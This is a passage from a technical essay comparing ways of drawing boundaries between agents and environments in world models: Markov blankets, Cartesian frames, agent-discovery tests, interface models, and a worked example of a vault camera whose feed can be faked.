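| Active | Sensory, active and internal states | The switch for the boiler |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states | The circuit |

The sensory and active states together form the blanket. The room and the circuit affect each other only through the sensor and the switch.

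Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that anything we can study must be distinguishable from the rest of the world, that it must therefore have a boundary, and that this boundary must be a Markov blanket. The last step is doubtful, because people can tell a cloud from the clear air around it without knowing of any variables that make the two independent.

Under Friston's wider theory, the free energy principle, the internal states of a thing with a blanket also behave as if they were inferring what is outside it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa treat this behavior as a further condition, so in their account a thing can have a blanket without having anything like beliefs.

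A definition like this is attractive for building a world model because it doesn't require any prior idea of an agent, goal or task. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa apply it to microscopic particles, planets, cells and people. Blankets can also be nested. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes cells that keep their own blankets while together forming an organism with a larger one, so a modeller could draw the boundary at either level.

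A model can also use a blanket to decide which internal details to leave out. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that two objects whose boundaries behave the same way over time have the same effect on their surroundings, whatever is inside them. If a mechanical thermostat and a digital one respond identically, a model of the building needs only one description for both. For an agent, the statistics of the blanket include its policy. They also include the environment's responses, so the same device in a different building may count as a different type of object.

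### In the model or in the world?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg, Joe Dewhurst and colleagues object that this literature conflates two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for analysing a model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be an actual boundary, such as a cell's membrane. The usefulness of Pearl blankets is not evidence that Friston blankets exist.

The heated room illustrates the worry. If a modeller leaves the radiator out of the graph, the arrow into the room comes straight from the boiler. The boiler then becomes part of the room's blanket, even though nothing in the building has changed.

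Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 has different properties among the whole numbers and among the real numbers. He adds that the free energy principle doesn't require anyone to believe its models are literally true. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two. A modeller can begin with a blanket as a convenience and add specific mechanisms, such as the processes by which a cell rebuilds its membrane, until the model amounts to a serious claim about a real boundary.

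Seth and colleagues have the better reply, but much of their evidence that the boundary is real comes from the biology they add. Ramstead defends the method by giving up the stronger claim that the boundaries exist in the world. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a similar position about agency, treating Markov blankets as useful redescriptions of systems whose organisation already makes them agents.

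### No direct contact is not enough

A modeller looking for a Markov blanket in the world can't assume there is one wherever two things affect each other only through a third. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) identify two definitions of a blanket in Friston's work. One requires that the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and the other requires that they be statistically independent given the present state of the boundary. The paper gives counterexamples showing that neither implies the other.

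A room behind an outside wall makes the problem easy to see. Let O, W and R be the temperatures of the outdoor air, the wall and the room, each measured from its average. The outdoor temperature fluctuates at random, with deviations that fade over about an hour, and

dW/dt = O − W and dR/dt = W − R

with time in hours. The outdoor air affects the room only through the wall. In the long run the outdoor and room temperatures have a correlation of 0.41. Among moments when the wall has the same temperature, the correlation is −0.58, so knowing the wall's temperature makes the dependence stronger. If the wall is at its average but the room is cold, the wall was probably colder a while ago. It must have been warming up, which means that the air outside is probably warm.

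*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) studies linear, noisy, weakly coupled systems, the simplest with the required features. The theory's conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have.

Their later paper measured the remaining dependence in two non-linear systems with six variables each. The first is a pair of chaotic Lorenz systems, coupled through one variable in each. An earlier paper by Friston and colleagues had found a blanket there after approximating the probabilities with a bell curve. Using ten million simulated trajectories and no such approximation, Aguilera and colleagues found that the blanket disappeared. (Conor Heins is an author of both papers.)

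The second is a small Ising model whose spins influence one another over time. When the influences are symmetric, the system settles into equilibrium and the blanket is exact. The probability of each state then depends only on its energy, which is the sum of one part that involves the inside and the boundary and another that involves the outside and the boundary. Once the boundary is fixed, the probability is therefore a product of one term for the inside and one for the outside. When the influences are asymmetric, the system never reaches equilibrium, and the inside and outside became more dependent the further the system was from it. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of living things, because organisms are not at equilibrium while they are alive.

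### Replies from size and from history

Supporters mostly accept these results for small systems. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) adds conditions that rule out some of the circulating flows that spread dependence. But Biehl and colleagues show that one set of added conditions has the odd consequence that sensory states can no longer affect internal states directly. In a thermostat, for example, information about the room could reach the circuit only through the thermostat's own switch.

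Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, work out when a lack of direct contact produces a blanket in systems whose long-run probabilities follow a bell curve. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), blankets are rare in small systems, but the chance of finding one approaches certainty as a sparsely connected system grows. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, explains that this result uses weak blankets, which may not completely separate the inside from the outside. A "blanket index" is zero for a perfect blanket and tends towards zero as systems get larger.

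A large system almost certainly has some Markov blanket, which makes the theory more widely applicable. But a biologist can't tell from this whether the membrane of a particular cell is one.

The other reply is to condition on the boundary's whole history. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the version based on present states is unsuitable for some simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on paths through time will work more broadly. The path-based version does work for the outside wall, because a complete record of the wall's temperature is enough to calculate the room's, apart from the fading effect of the room's starting temperature. Knowing the outdoor temperature as well would not improve the calculation.

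A history isn't always enough, though. Imagine a wall between two heated flats, with a single temperature that responds to the air on both sides:

dW/dt = A + B − 2W

The wall's history now reveals A + B at every moment, so if one flat is warmer than expected, the other must be cooler by the same amount. The wall is a collider, and conditioning on its history makes the flats completely dependent. Beck and Ramstead's claim that paths are independent given a boundary that responds to both sides is therefore false in this case. It holds if the boundary has separate sensory and active parts, as in Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's four-part version. For the flats, this means giving each face of the wall its own temperature, so that each face touches only one flat and the other face. Whether the wall is a blanket therefore depends on how finely the modeller describes it.

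### A test on spots that reproduce

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the idea on a large, lifelike system. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse. Under the right conditions, one of them forms spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die. Pearson simulated the model on a grid with about two million variables and collected some 96,000 observations of individual spots. He represented the inside of a spot by the average concentration near its centre, and the outside by the average in a ring just beyond its edge.

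Pearson first took the boundary to be the net flow of the two chemicals across the edge. The inside and outside shared about 0.11 bits of information without conditioning, and 0.19 bits given the flow. Like the wall between the flats, the flow is a collider because it depends on both sides. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the shared information only to 0.09 bits.

Pearson then tried thicker boundaries, using the flow together with a band of the surrounding fluid. The outside was now a ring beyond the band. For comparison, the same test used disks of equal size placed where there were no spots. The remaining dependence, in bits and with values below zero treated as zero, was:

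| Width of the band in pixels | Spots | Empty disks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 |

A spot's radius is about 21 pixels, so a band roughly one radius thick separates the spot from what lies beyond it. But a thinner band is enough to separate an arbitrary patch of fluid from what lies beyond it. Supporters are right that a blanket exists in this large system, but it doesn't distinguish a spot from its surroundings.

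Pearson's test is limited because it used averages for the inside and outside, looked at single moments instead of histories, and covered only one range of conditions in a deterministic system, whereas Friston's theory assumes noise. A version based on paths might do better with a thin boundary, and the empty disks would be a useful comparison for that version too.

### Too many blankets

Pearson's disks are one example of a more general problem. In the cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied, each cell's next colour depends on three cells. Under Pearl's rule, every cell at every moment therefore has a blanket of ten others: three at the previous step, three at the next, and the two nearest on each side at the same step. These blankets depend only on which cells affect which, not on the pattern the cells form, so a cell in the middle of a blank row has one, as does a cell in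 a traffic jam.

Beck and Ramstead accept this criticism. They say that a blanket is only one possible way to divide a system in two, and that the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of parts. To narrow the choice, much of Friston's literature also requires the boundary to consist of the same elements over time. This requirement excludes arbitrary parcels of moving air, because molecules pass in and out of them.

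The requirement that a boundary keep the same material also excludes living things, since a cell replaces the molecules of its membrane. It excludes a flame burning along a fuse, because the flame consists of different material at every moment, but it admits any fixed stretch of the fuse, burning or not. Beck and Ramstead call the requirement both too strict and too loose.

### Detecting boundaries that move

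Their answer is to let different elements make up the boundary at different times. Their algorithm labels each observed element according to whether it currently belongs to an object, the object's boundary or the environment. An element must become part of the boundary before it can move from the object to the environment.

The algorithm doesn't know the labels in advance. It describes the object, boundary and environment with a few hidden variables each, and forbids direct influence between the object's variables and the environment's. It then repeats three steps:

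- With the labels held fixed, estimate the hidden variables over time.
- With those estimates, find the most probable label for each element at each moment.
- Update the rules by which the hidden variables and labels change.

A model scores better when it fits the data well and has simple dynamics. Beck and Ramstead ran the procedure at least ten times on each test system and reported the run with the best score.

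In Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls, an older method with fixed blankets always picked out the middle ball. The new method most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly at each collision. Its second most common result made the still balls the boundary between the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Both are natural ways to see the toy, but they place the boundary differently for the same data.

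For a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. This is the clearest success, because no fixed set of fuel particles could have been the object. Some runs instead labelled the burned stretch behind the flame as the object, but they scored worse. Strangely, in the best solution the environment's variables tracked the flame's position, while the object's variables tracked how much heat the flame gave off.

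The third test used a single point moving chaotically between the two lobes of a Lorenz attractor. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. It had found two modes of behaviour, which may be useful to a modeller but are not an object and its surroundings in any ordinary sense.

The last example was a simulation in which drifting particles organise themselves into something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects but used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight one. It treated a change in the membrane's behaviour as the arrival of a new kind of object. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels.

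These results answer the objection about changing matter, at least in simulation. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm finds the right boundaries, since Beck and Ramstead mostly judged the labels by whether they matched human intuition. Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version can't be relied on for prediction. Its linear rules treat any non-linear behaviour as noise, and without new data its labels soon become equally likely. A world model would need a version that fixes both problems.

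The algorithm also changes the basis of the view. A division is eligible if it has a Markov blanket, and the algorithm chooses among eligible divisions by how simple the resulting dynamics are. Beck has said in an online comment that it takes a blanket's statistics, and not just a blanket, to define an object. According to the paper, its labels have no special metaphysical significance and are good if they help with prediction, generalisation and compression. Shalizi and Moore prefer one level of description to another for a similar reason.

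In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) added a criterion other than simplicity to the score, simulating cups as 30 points along a vertical line and penalising boundaries that didn't meet a designer's requirements. For the same double-walled cup, the usual boundary had 3 points under the requirements for an espresso cup and 21 under those for a travel mug. Possati presents this as an illustration, not a validation, and the program replaced most of Beck and Ramstead's inference with a simple comparison of averages. A large enough penalty will move almost any boundary. Still, the example is a reason for caution about inferring a boundary from data that only weakly favour one, and it gives some support to the view that the modeller chooses the boundary.

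### Boundaries as something to respect

In *«Boundaries»*, a series of essays from 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses Markov blankets for a different purpose. He argues that utility theory, which describes agents by their preferences, lacks the concept of a boundary, which people rely on when they deal with one another. Cell membranes, the walls of a home and national borders each mark off a region where outsiders should not interfere freely.

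Critch divides the world into an environment, an inside, and a boundary with a passive part (which takes things in) and an active part (which acts on the world). Two quantities measure how much the boundary leaks from one moment to the next:

- Infiltration is the information that the environment now gives about the next state of the inside and active boundary, for someone who already knows the present inside and boundary.
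- Exfiltration is the information that the inside now gives about the next state of the environment and passive boundary, for someone who already knows the present environment and boundary.

A boundary is perfect if both are zero, and real boundaries are approximate. This definition avoids the problem with the outside wall. Over a short time step, the current temperatures of the wall and the room are enough to predict the room's next temperature, so infiltration is practically zero even though the wall fails the test based only on present states.

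The idea would distinguish an AI system that offers someone an argument, which reaches them through their senses, from one that alters their brain directly. It could help protect a person without a full account of what that person wants, a considerable advantage if such an account is hard to get.

But measuring leakage does not by itself separate acceptable influence from harmful influence. A lie can do harm even though it enters through the ears like any other sentence, and so can carbon monoxide, which enters through the lungs with the rest of the air. Surgery can be acceptable even though it cuts through the skin, because the patient has consented. A tumour may also have a well-defined boundary, but nobody thinks a doctor should respect it. Someone still has to decide whose boundaries count and what may cross them.

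## The view that the modeller draws the boundary

Anyone who describes an agent and its environment has to decide which parts of the world belong to each. The standard formalism fixes this division in advance and lets only actions and observations cross it. The boundary is less clear for real agents. For example, the chip in a heating controller warms the room a little, an engineer can change the controller's program, and an exact model of the room would have to include the controller's own decisions. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it models and no sharp line separates the two.

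One response is to treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the description. The modeller chooses an interface between the two, and the same world can have many such interfaces. The boundary only has to separate what counts as a choice from what counts as a circumstance, and unlike a Markov blanket, it doesn't have to make the inside statistically independent of the outside.

### Choices, circumstances and worlds

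Garrabrant developed the theory of Cartesian frames to compare such divisions. A frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for every pair:

A × E → W

In Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020), a set of slides, a person leaves home with or without an umbrella, and it rains or shines:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
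| Umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

The agent can ensure a property of the world if some row has that property in every column, and can prevent it if some row lacks it in every column. It controls the property if it can do both. It observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. Here the person controls whether they carry the umbrella and observes nothing.

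If the person looks out of the window first, the table gains two rows: carry the umbrella only in rain, and carry it only in sun. Redrawing the line around the same four worlds changes the answers more drastically. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an essay that sets out the theory, considers an agent that includes the weather and a bystander who has no choices at all. Leaving aside properties that are always true or always false, the four frames give:

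| Agent | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|
| Person who hasn't seen the weather | Umbrella | Nothing |
| Person who has seen the weather | Umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | Weather |
| Person and weather together | Everything | Nothing |
| Bystander | Nothing | Everything |

In this theory, observing something means being able to base a choice on it. A bystander with only one option meets that condition trivially, so it counts as observing everything, which seems strange when the all-powerful agent observes nothing.

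No agent can both control and observe the same property, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. If the person who controls whether they carry the umbrella could also observe it, they would need the option of carrying it exactly when they don't, which is impossible. A modeller who moves something from the environment into the agent may therefore give the agent control of a property, but the agent can then no longer observe it.

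Adding a single column can eliminate control in this sense. Suppose a meteor strikes before the person is born in the new column. The meteor world then appears in every row, so the person controls nothing. The essay's remedy is to make the assumption explicit and say that the person controls the umbrella if no meteor strikes.

The grain also affects what the person controls. The paper *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) shows how to replace each world in a frame with a coarser one. Suppose the coarse worlds record only whether the person gets wet. Taking the umbrella ensures that they stay dry, but no option ensures that they get wet, because the sun might shine. The person therefore no longer controls anything. Always carrying the umbrella and carrying it only in rain also become the same act, since both keep the person dry in any weather.

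Boundaries can also nest. A company can be one agent, its sales department a smaller agent within it, and a personal assistant an even smaller one, who might belong to the sales department but not the finance department.

The theory describes what an agent could do once someone has drawn the line, but not where to draw it. If we swap the rows and columns of the umbrella table, the weather becomes an agent that chooses between rain and sun, with the person as its environment, and the mathematics works equally well. (Garrabrant's later work on finite factored sets, the subject of AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), aims to do without agency as a basic notion.)

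### A test that the weather fails

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This test is meant to distinguish a person from the weather.

Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. If experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The experimenters have to change the ice for a long series of trials so that the mouse has a chance to learn.

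Further experiments can reveal the mouse's goal. If the chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. An existing thermostat also fails, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is likewise an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't once its parameters are frozen.

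The test therefore depends on a boundary in time, and moving it can have practical consequences. Some researchers worry that recommender systems will push users towards extreme views, because users with such views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. But if the designers fitted that model to past users, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, and a diagram that omits the origin of the user model does not show this.

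A modeller can also choose the number of agents, within limits. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the reward of each action and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. A detailed model has two agents, since the critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high estimate. A coarser model leaves out the estimates and has one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models, but they reject one in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is a fixed mechanism, because it implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

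Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and the agents they belong to, but the proof requires strong assumptions. For instance, every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenters must be able to impose any rule on any variable. These assumptions are most realistic in software, where experiments are easy to run.

### Three models across one interface

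Even after someone has fixed the interface, it is not clear what a world model should be a model of. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish:

- an environment model, which predicts observations for any sequence of actions;
- an agent model, which predicts actions for any sequence of observations; and
- a joint model, which predicts the actions and observations that the coupled pair actually produces.

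Each has its own causal states, because histories that are equivalent for one kind of prediction may not be equivalent for another.

In their example, the environment is a hidden switch that is on or off. The action "reset" sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, a noisy sensor reports the switch's position. Suppose the sensor is wrong one time in ten.

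An environment model has to cover any number of holds. If the sensor reads "on" after a reset, the switch is on with probability 0.9. That probability rises to 0.988 if the sensor reads "on" again after a hold, and to 0.9986 after another hold with the same reading. It keeps rising with each further hold that reads "on", and each value gives a slightly different forecast for the next reading. The environment model therefore has infinitely many causal states, although the switch has only two positions.

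Now a simple controller operates the switch. It resets, then holds. If the sensor reads "on" after this hold, it holds once more before resetting. Otherwise it resets at once. The agent model needs only three states, one for each stage of this routine. The joint model needs five:

| Controller's next action | Readings since the reset | Chance that the switch is on | Chance that the next reading is "on" |
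|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | No longer matter | No longer matters | 0.50 |
| First hold | On | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| First hold | Off | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | On, on | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | Off, on | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to the actions that the controller takes. It has the same five states plus a sixth, which it enters as soon as it is given an action the controller would not have taken at that point. In general, the joint model determines the restricted model, though not the unrestricted one, so the restricted model never needs more than one extra state.

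This matters for any model that learns only from its agent's own behaviour. The records of this controller never contain three holds in a row, so they fit equally well with a switch that breaks at the third hold. A small model trained on them could predict every reading as well as possible and still be wrong about the switch. A neural network has no sixth state to warn its user, so it will return some forecast for the third hold anyway. The MuZero models that He and colleagues studied were similarly unreliable for actions that the agents seldom took.

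Exploration helps but has drawbacks. If the controller occasionally picked an action at random, any sequence of holds could occur, and both the joint model and the restricted model would need infinitely many states. Long runs of holds would still be rare in the records, so a learner would have little evidence about them.

### Many worlds behind one interface

Testing an AI agent in simulation raises the opposite question of how much of the world the simulation must contain, given an interface. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, define an interface as the probability of every sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. Their title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which cannot tell a computer's signals from those of a real world. Any simulation that reproduces the interface exactly is sufficient, because no agent, however capable, can distinguish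 it from the world.

One of their examples is a robot that handles a deck of cards but sees only the colour of the top card. It can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck. Suppose there are 13 cards, six of them red. The deck has about 6.2 billion possible orders, but a simulator only has to store the order of the colours, which has 1,716 possibilities. This reduction depends entirely on what the robot can sense and do. If the robot can also feel that one card has a bent corner, it will be able to tell the smaller simulator from a real deck.

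Many models generate the same interface, and Rosas and colleagues show that no single one is best for every purpose. A modeller who wants to use the least memory can begin by merging states that behave identically, as in a bisimulation, but this may not reach the minimum. If one state's forecasts are always the average of two others', a coin toss between those two can replace it, even though no two of the three behave identically. Sometimes this kind of replacement requires negative weights. If the modeller allows them, a finite model can always be reduced to the fewest possible states and still give correct probabilities for the outcomes. But nobody can sample a state with a negative probability, so the model's internal history can't be simulated or easily interpreted.

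To find out what an agent could learn, the modeller needs a predictive model, whose states contain only information from past actions and outcomes. The smallest such model is unique and is built from causal states. It can be far larger than a simulator because it represents everything an agent could come to believe, whereas a simulator of the switch only has to store "on" or "off".

A tester who wants to know what led to a bad outcome would like a model that also runs backwards. A model can do this only if the next state and the action that led to it are enough to give the probabilities of the previous state. Suppose the robot starts with a deck in a known order, moves some cards to the back and then shuffles. The tester can't tell from the shuffled deck how many cards the robot moved, so inferring the order before the shuffle requires knowing the earlier actions, and the condition fails.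 If the robot could move the back card to the top instead of shuffling, every action could be undone and the model would be reversible. When a model isn't reversible, the tester can still use later outcomes to infer which earlier states were likely, though those inferences may not form a model that generates the interface.

### Lines inside the model

A modeller can also draw boundaries inside the environment. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) study how to split one large world model into smaller ones that pass signals to each other. In their simplest example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. One module tracks the agent's horizontal position and the other tracks its vertical position. On a 100-by-100 grid, a single model has 10,000 states, while the two modules have 100 each. Each module can also update its beliefs using only the actions and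 observations that concern it.

Finding the modules in a model that someone else has built or trained is harder. Boyd and colleagues look for groups of variables that can produce their outputs step by step from the signals they receive. If a proposed module's outputs would depend on inputs it has not yet received, the split is wrong, because no physical mechanism could work that way. Boyd and colleagues propose one measure of this failure for models whose latent variables are available and another that uses only observable signals.

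The results cover only networks without feedback, in which a module's outputs never affect its later inputs. They therefore apply to splitting the grid, but not to splitting a heated building into a thermostat and a room, which continually affect each other.

### What makes one line better than another

If any boundary is allowed, a modeller could put half of a thermostat's circuit in the agent and the other half in the room. Supporters of the view need a reason to call this a bad choice.

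An engineer usually draws the boundary around what a controller can set, as Chanfreut and colleagues did with the heat from the radiators. The facts limit even this choice, because the group could not have left thin, fast-changing walls outside the system.

Choosing the boundary that gives the smallest model can discard information the user needs, as the switch shows. The five-state joint model is much smaller than the environment model because it leaves out what would happen if the controller acted differently. A planner needs that information to compare actions, but the joint model is better for someone who only wants to forecast the controller's routine.

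Kenton and colleagues compare their test for finding agents with several alternatives. Orseau and colleagues count a system as an agent if an objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that a single yes-or-no decision is already too short to compress, and that a rock of the right size might qualify by accident. Flint looks for parts of the world that move predictably towards a small set of outcomes, but this doesn't settle which part is the agent and which is its environment. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test handles the rock better, and it can rule out a mistaken diagram such as the one with the critic as the only agent. But the modeller still has to decide whether to include a thermostat's designers, and that depends on the question. The device alone is enough to predict tonight's temperature, but the design process matters more for explaining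 why the device seems to pursue a goal.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests making conclusions less sensitive to exactly where the boundary is drawn. It isn't obvious whether a speaker's output is the movement of their mouth or the words they say. If the theory covers only what the speaker can bring about, both count, and the modeller doesn't have to choose. A claim about an agent is suspect if it fails when the boundary moves slightly. This is a useful check, but it doesn't select a boundary.

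These answers make the view more plausible than the claim that any line is as good as another. People choose the question and the line, but the world determines whether the line suits the question. The answers are weaker on the choices that come before the line. Kenton and colleagues assume a list of variables and a procedure for measuring and setting each one, Rosas and colleagues assume a list of actions and outcomes, and Garrabrant assumes a set of possible worlds. None of them starts from the positions and momenta of molecules, so somebody has to choose a grain before any of these methods can compare boundaries.

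## Do the criteria agree? One small system worked through

Each criterion so far has come with its own examples, so it is hard to tell whether two criteria would lead to the same model of the same system. A system with four states is small enough to check, because there are only 15 ways to group the states.

Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault. The setting comes from a thought experiment in AI safety research, and the numbers are invented. At each step, a thief takes the diamond with probability 0.1. Independently, someone replaces the camera's feed with a fake one with probability 0.05. Both changes are permanent. The true feed shows whatever is in the vault, while the fake one always shows the diamond.

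| Current state | Picture | Next: present, true | Next: present, fake | Next: stolen, true | Next: stolen, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, true | Diamond | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Present, fake | Diamond | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stolen, true | Empty vault | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stolen, fake | Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Groupings that predict themselves

Seven of the 15 groupings pass the test for strong lumpability:

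- all four states apart;
- all four states together;
- diamond status (present or stolen);
- feed status (true or fake);
- three classes that merge the two fake-feed states;
- three classes that merge the two stolen states;
- "present, true" against everything else.

A grouping that passes is both Markov and informationally closed, properties that *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) lists as separate requirements.

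Grouping the states by what the picture shows fails the Markov test, although grouping them by whether the diamond is present passes. The picture puts "stolen, true" in one group and the other three states in another, but within that second group, the chance that the picture will show an empty vault at the next step is 0.095 from "present, true" and zero from the two fake-feed states. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* that whether a coarse description is Markov can depend on which property of the system someone asks about.

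The test should use the transition table, not the system's long-run behaviour. Rosas and colleagues prove that an entropy test is equivalent to strong lumpability only for systems that meet certain conditions, including being able to get from any state to any other. This system fails that condition because it eventually reaches "stolen, fake" and stays there. From then on, all 15 groupings predict their own futures perfectly.

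An observer who wants to predict the picture can start by grouping states by the picture's two values, then split groups until the result is lumpable. One split, separating "present, true" from the two fake-feed states, is enough and gives three classes: "present, true", "stolen, true" and "fake". Once the feed is fake, the picture will show the diamond whether or not it is still there, so the "fake" class doesn't record whether the diamond is present.

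Suppose someone sees only the picture. If the system starts in "present, true" and the next 20 pictures all show the diamond, the feed is fake with probability 0.88, and the diamond is still in the vault with probability only 0.33. The three-class model gives the first probability but not the second. The observer's forecast changes slightly with every further picture of the diamond, so the picture has infinitely many causal states, like the light on boiler 2.

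### The strongest and longest-lasting variable

For the six lumpable groupings with more than one group, effective information (EI) comes to:

| Description | EI in bits | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Feed status | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| All four states | 1.613 | 0.807 |
| Three classes, fake-feed states merged | 1.237 | 0.781 |
| Diamond status | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Three classes, stolen states merged | 1.171 | 0.739 |
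| "Present, true" or not | 0.686 | 0.686 |

The four-state description has the most bits, so it ranks first under Hoel's original theory. The revised theory divides the bits by their maximum, log₂ of the number of states, which puts feed status first. Feed status also scores higher than the eight groupings that aren't lumpable. The closest of these, at 0.851, separates "stolen, fake" from the rest.

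Feed status scores highest because fakes are rarer than thefts. If we swap the two probabilities, diamond status gets 0.855 and feed status gets 0.758. Because the two processes are independent, the four-state share is the average of the two variables' shares, so the full description can never score higher than both. Here, then, the score identifies the more stable variable, which may not be the one anyone cares about.

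Asking what still matters much later gives the same preference, for the same reason. If each variable starts at even odds, feed status now shares 0.21 bits with feed status 20 steps later, while the figure for the diamond is 0.06 bits. (The example has no distances, so only the part of the statistical physics view that concerns time applies.)

### Stealing, faking and repairing

Suppose a coarse model has variables for the diamond and the picture but not for the feed. Stealing the diamond changes the picture to an empty vault if the feed is true, but doesn't change the picture if the feed is fake. "Steal the diamond" therefore has no single effect on the picture in this model.

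The modeller could use an average, as in Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstraction, but the average changes with time. If the feed starts out true, a theft would change the picture with probability 0.95 after one step, 0.60 after ten and 0.36 after twenty.

The three-class model handles both stealing and faking. Stealing the diamond turns "present, true" into "stolen, true" and leaves "fake" unchanged. Faking the feed turns either true-feed state into "fake".

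It fails when somebody can repair the camera. The camera then shows the true picture again, either the diamond or an empty vault, but the class "fake" doesn't record which. If repair is a possible intervention, the model needs all four states, even if its only purpose is to predict the picture.

Rewards have a similar effect. For an agent that only watches, a reward for a picture of the diamond gives a bisimulation with three classes, while a reward for the diamond itself gives one with two, present and stolen. If the agent can also repair the camera, the picture reward gives four classes, but the diamond reward still gives two because a repair doesn't move the diamond.

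Two classes are enough to define where the diamond is and how that changes. An agent that has to infer the diamond's location from the camera needs more, because it also has to consider whether the feed is fake. The coarsest lumpable grouping that determines both the picture and the diamond's location keeps all four states separate.

### A second sensor

Suppose the owner puts a tamper-proof weight sensor under the diamond. For Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent of the two sensors would be a fact that can be learned from either sensor alone and that accounts for all the dependence between them.

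When the feed is certain to be true, both sensors always reveal whether the diamond is present. Once a fake is possible, a picture of the diamond can occur with either weight reading, and a reading of no weight can occur with either picture, so there is no fact that both sensors always reveal. The readings are still dependent, so no exact natural latent exists.

An approximate one might work for a while. Whether the diamond is present determines the weight reading, so the two sensors are independent given that fact, and the mediation error is zero. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the diamond that remains after seeing the current picture. Starting from "present, true", this error is 0.04 bits after one step but 0.60 bits after ten, when the total uncertainty about the diamond is 0.93 bits.

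The new sensor also changes the interface. A model needs the three classes to reproduce the camera's pictures alone, two to reproduce the weight sensor's readings alone, and all four to reproduce both. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues call an interface fully observable if the latest outcome and the current action predict the next outcome as well as the full history does. The weight sensor alone meets this definition, but the camera alone and the two sensors together do not. Both sensors give the same readings in "present, true" and "present, fake", but the model must distinguish these states because a later theft would look different on camera.

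Under Pearl's rule, a Markov blanket around the diamond has to include the same hidden variable, the feed status, as well as the picture and the diamond's own state one step before and after. The diamond and the feed never affect each other, and after ten steps they share no information. Given the current picture, however, they share 0.23 bits, because the picture depends on both, which makes it a collider.

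### The verdicts side by side

| Criterion, as applied here | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Predicts its own future | Any of seven groupings |
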